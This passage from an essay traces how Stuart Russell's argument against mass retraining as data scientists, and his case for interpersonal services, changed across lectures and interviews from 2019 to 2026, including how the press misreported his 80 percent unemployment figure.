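The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects home health and personal care aides to account for about one in seven of the jobs the US adds by 2035. But in Russell's scenario, those new jobs would employ only about 2 percent of the Americans who needed other work.

The projections assume gradual change, however, and cannot show what people would buy if machines made most other things very cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts that spending will move to a "relational sector", where the person who provides a service is part of its value, as with teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers. He compares this shift to the one away from farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on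 other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes account for more than three quarters of such shifts between industries. If richer people want more human attention, cheap goods will leave them more money to pay for it.

This is a better argument for Russell's forecast than any in his own book, but part of its evidence concerns a different motive, the desire to have what others lack. In experiments by Imas and a colleague, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others could not have it. Exclusivity raised the value of human-made art prints by 44 percent and of AI-made prints by 21 percent. That desire can support expensive restaurants and handmade suits, but it is a poor basis for services that everyone is supposed to receive.

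Imas also acknowledges that labour's share of total income may fall, and that his argument works best in rich countries. Developing countries that have made goods for richer ones may lose that income before they can pay for more services at home. Fortune (2026) reports a related analysis from Yale, in which a person's skill is worth the computing power needed to replace it. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, labour's relative role shrinks but average wages rise even after machines can do everything people do, though many people could still become poorer.

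The remaining difficulty is finding customers who can pay. People who have lost their jobs could in principle employ one another, with a tutor paying a therapist, who pays a gardening teacher. But they would also buy food, electricity and other goods that machines produce, and that money would go to the machines' owners. It would return to them only if the owners spent enough of it on human services, or if governments taxed and redistributed it. Russell discusses UBI and interpersonal services as two different futures, but most people may need a UBI to pay for the services.

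## How the comparison has been used since 2019

The lifeboat sentence seems to have gone almost unnoticed. Web searches for its wording find no page that quotes it, though they miss many printed books, paywalled academic papers and translations, where it may have been used. Russell also seems to have dropped the image. In later interviews he still argued that the world needs few data scientists, with bigger numbers each time, and he made the case for interpersonal services even more often.

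### The third Reith Lecture

Russell gave the 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series by a leading thinker. He recorded the third of his four lectures, *AI in the economy* (2021), at Edinburgh University, and Radio 4 broadcast it on 15 December. The BBC World Service description mentions the advantages that people may keep over machines, and says Russell wanted more investment in the humanities and the arts, and higher status and pay for some professions. This matches the case for interpersonal services in his book.

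A socialist website published a summary, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, in June 2022. It shows that Russell used the housepainting example again and expected AI with general human abilities to reduce employment in "virtually all sectors"; in the book he had expected this in most industries. He also said he knew of no near-term answer to growing inequality "other than redistribution".

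Gavin Oldham of Share Radio replied within days. He understood Russell to predict that most people would live on a universal basic income, while a few kept jobs that benefit from a human touch. Oldham found this bleak and thought Russell should have called for technology companies to give their users shares, so that dividends could replace wages. He may have underrated the role of those jobs in Russell's prediction, since Russell's book describes most people doing such work and the World Service description emphasizes it.

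Neither writer mentions data scientists or a lifeboat. Both accounts are short, so Russell could have used the line in Edinburgh without either writer reporting it.

### "A drop in the bucket"

Russell gave an interview to Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, apparently within weeks of the lectures. This time he did bring up data science, saying that the world did not need 2.5 billion data scientists and that he was not sure it needed even 2.5 million. He called this "a drop in the bucket".

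Russell uses the bucket to make the same point as the lifeboat, but with even fewer jobs, enough for only 0.1 percent of the workers. His new figure is probably too low, since American employment rates suggest more than twice as many jobs, but doubling it would not make the remedy adequate.

He then said that the world needs more people to look after the elderly and tutor young children, the kind of work he favours, but that it is hard to turn someone who has driven a truck for 25 years into a carer. Carers need knowledge, aptitude and "even inclination". Unlike data science, care may have plenty of jobs, but many of the people who need them may be unsuited to the work or not want it.

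Russell's remarks on the podcast also suggest where the book's billion jobs might come from. He said that better machine vision could affect 500 million jobs, and machines able to understand language another 500 million, but he gave no source for either number. As a smaller example, he described the many warehouses where robots already carry shelves to a worker, who picks out the right item. He estimated that three or four million people have this job, and said a robot that could pick reliably would replace them "at a stroke", since companies would not have to reorganise anything else. He also gave the example of taxi drivers, estimating that there are about 25 million of them.

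Russell used another image for the longer term. He thought that if technology could make a twin of every person on Earth, more cheerful than the original and willing to work for nothing, nobody would keep their job.

One twin per person would not quite support that conclusion. Once all the twins were busy, employers who wanted more work done would still have a reason to hire people, though perhaps at very low wages. Russell's argument depends on machines that companies can copy cheaply and in any number, which is easier with software than with robots. A real twin would also know what it is like to lose a parent or be jilted. Russell expects this knowledge to give people an advantage over machines in interpersonal work, so his exception for that work assumes that machines are less like us than the twins are.

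### The search for a destination

In the book, the lifeboat sentence leads to the question of what a transition plan should aim for. Russell took that question to the Forum in 2019, suggesting to Kay Firth-Butterfield, its head of AI, that economists and science fiction writers work on it together. The pandemic disrupted the original plan for a meeting, but the Forum did hold workshops.

On the podcast, Russell said he hoped the science fiction writers would supply imagination and the economists would keep it realistic. Science fiction has some attractive worlds, but economists object that the incentives in them would not work. Economists, he complained, "don't really invent things". At a dinner in Davos in 2015, several of them had called technological unemployment the world's biggest economic problem, and then proposed private unemployment insurance.

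This work became the Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* project. Radio Davos' *The promises and perils of AI* lists a report with the same name as further reading for the interview.

The World Economic Forum also published a shorter video version, *What is AI* (2022). The video keeps the twins and the interpersonal professions but leaves out the data scientists, the truck driver, and any sign that Russell objected to mass retraining.

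### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Russell's next known remark about data scientists is from December 2025, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an interview with the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett for The Diary Of A CEO. They had been discussing reports that Amazon planned to replace 600,000 workers with robots. Bartlett also mentioned a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI would change the world ten times as much as the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times as fast.

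Russell said governments used to answer such worries by promising to retrain everyone as data scientists. He called that ridiculous and said, "The world doesn't need 4 billion data scientists." He and Bartlett agreed that many people couldn't do the job or wouldn't be interested in it, an objection the lifeboat passage doesn't make. Russell then said governments were suddenly "staring, you know, 80% unemployment in the face" and wondering how society would hold together.

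He gave no date or source for the 80 percent. The episode's title mentions 2030, but Russell did not connect the figure with that year. He was describing a prospect that governments had begun to worry about, and he then said they had to plan for it.

A little later he used the same number differently. He pointed out that therapists are mostly self-employed, and asked what would happen to government finances if "80% of the population" moved from regular employment into self-employment. Those people would still have work, much of it presumably interpersonal. The figure is best understood as a rough guess at how many people could lose conventional jobs. Whether they would then be unemployed depends on what else they could do.

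Russell still favoured interpersonal services. He said he would recommend them to his own children, and he expected roles such as life coaching to "expand dramatically". He had also become more critical of universal basic income, which he called "an admission of failure" because it gives people money but no economic role.

In another mention of Singapore, Russell praised its government as far-sighted and said that, as a small country, it had worked out what its people could do in the new economy. He did not explain what that was. He said larger countries urgently needed their own answers. His remarks are close to Yong Ying-I's exception in endnote 27, although he did not mention her.

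Russell does mention cruise ships in the interview, but he was talking about the animated film *WALL-E*, not retraining. In the film, people live on cruise ships in space, do nothing useful and look like enormous babies. The ship in his 2019 comparison was full of people about to lose their work, while here it stood for what their lives might be like afterwards.

### How the numbers and dates changed

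| When | Where | Too many data scientists | How many the world might need | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Architects of Intelligence* | 1 billion | A few million | None |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | About 1 billion | 5 to 10 million, including robot engineers | Lifeboat |
| Around the end of 2021 | World Economic Forum podcast | 2.5 billion | Perhaps fewer than 2.5 million | Drop in the bucket |
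| 2025 | The Diary of a CEO | 4 billion | No figure | None |

The number of people to retrain in Russell's comparison rose from one billion to four billion in seven years, but the four figures don't all measure the same thing. The billion in the book covers only routine labour. Four billion is slightly more than the world's labour force, and Russell used it in a conversation about machines that could do almost any job. Taken literally, 80 percent unemployment would mean about three billion people out of work, three times the number in the book.

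In 2025 Russell also described governments' change of mind about data scientists as recent, although he wrote in the book that most of them had given up the idea by 2019. He has not named any government that did so.

Russell's timeline has changed much less than his numbers, and he still measures it in decades. On the World Economic Forum podcast he said that experts' median date for general-purpose AI, able to do any intellectual task a person can, was around 2045, and that he was a little more conservative. He told The Diary Of A CEO that such AI was "virtually certain" in the coming decades unless something like a nuclear war prevented it or people chose not to build it. But he expected it to take longer than the five years or so that many company heads predicted.

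### January 2026

The journalist Luisa Bomke interviewed Russell at the DLD technology conference in Munich in January 2026. An English version, Bomke's *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (2026), is dated 23 January, and the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) printed the interview on 29 January. Russell did not mention data scientists, a lifeboat or interpersonal services in the interview.

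Russell was cautious about the near future. He said AI still needed new ideas to match people at everything, and he put the chance of these arriving before the investment bubble burst at about 25 percent. He told Handelsblatt that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had replaced customer service staff with AI and hired people again six months later. He thought the effect on jobs would depend on the industry. He repeated the point of his housepainting example, using the saturated car market of the 1920s.

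Russell described many modern jobs, including his own and Bomke's, as language in, language out, and thought they would become more vulnerable as AI made fewer mistakes. Much of a data scientist's work also fits that description, but so do therapy, coaching and tutoring, which consist largely of conversation. Russell did not address this in the interview.

He did mention one way to protect human work, a rule that only people may practise certain professions. He joked that politicians would be the first to protect their own profession.

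### How others have reported him

Journalists repeated the 80 percent figure from the December interview but left out the data scientists. Four days after the podcast came out, Kanchwala (2025), in *Massive Job Cut Claim*, reported that Russell thought AI could eventually automate around 80 percent of existing jobs. This changes the claim, because automating a job need not leave anyone permanently unemployed, and it presents as Russell's own view something he had said governments feared. The Hans India's *AI Could Replace 80% of Jobs, Warns Pioneer Stuart Russell* extended the claim to up to 80 percent of jobs worldwide.

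Kanchwala also wrote that Russell urged governments to change their education and economic policies, "from universal basic income to retraining programmes", which would lead readers to think he supported both. Russell had called for new kinds of education and new professions, but he had described a basic income as a failure and the one retraining plan he discussed, turning everyone into data scientists, as ridiculous.

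The coverage also changed which workers seemed in danger. Both headlines mention chief executives, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, repeated the warnings about executives and surgeons in February 2026, when Russell was due to speak at its AI summit. On page 120 of the book, he worried mainly about people who cannot compete for such highly skilled jobs.
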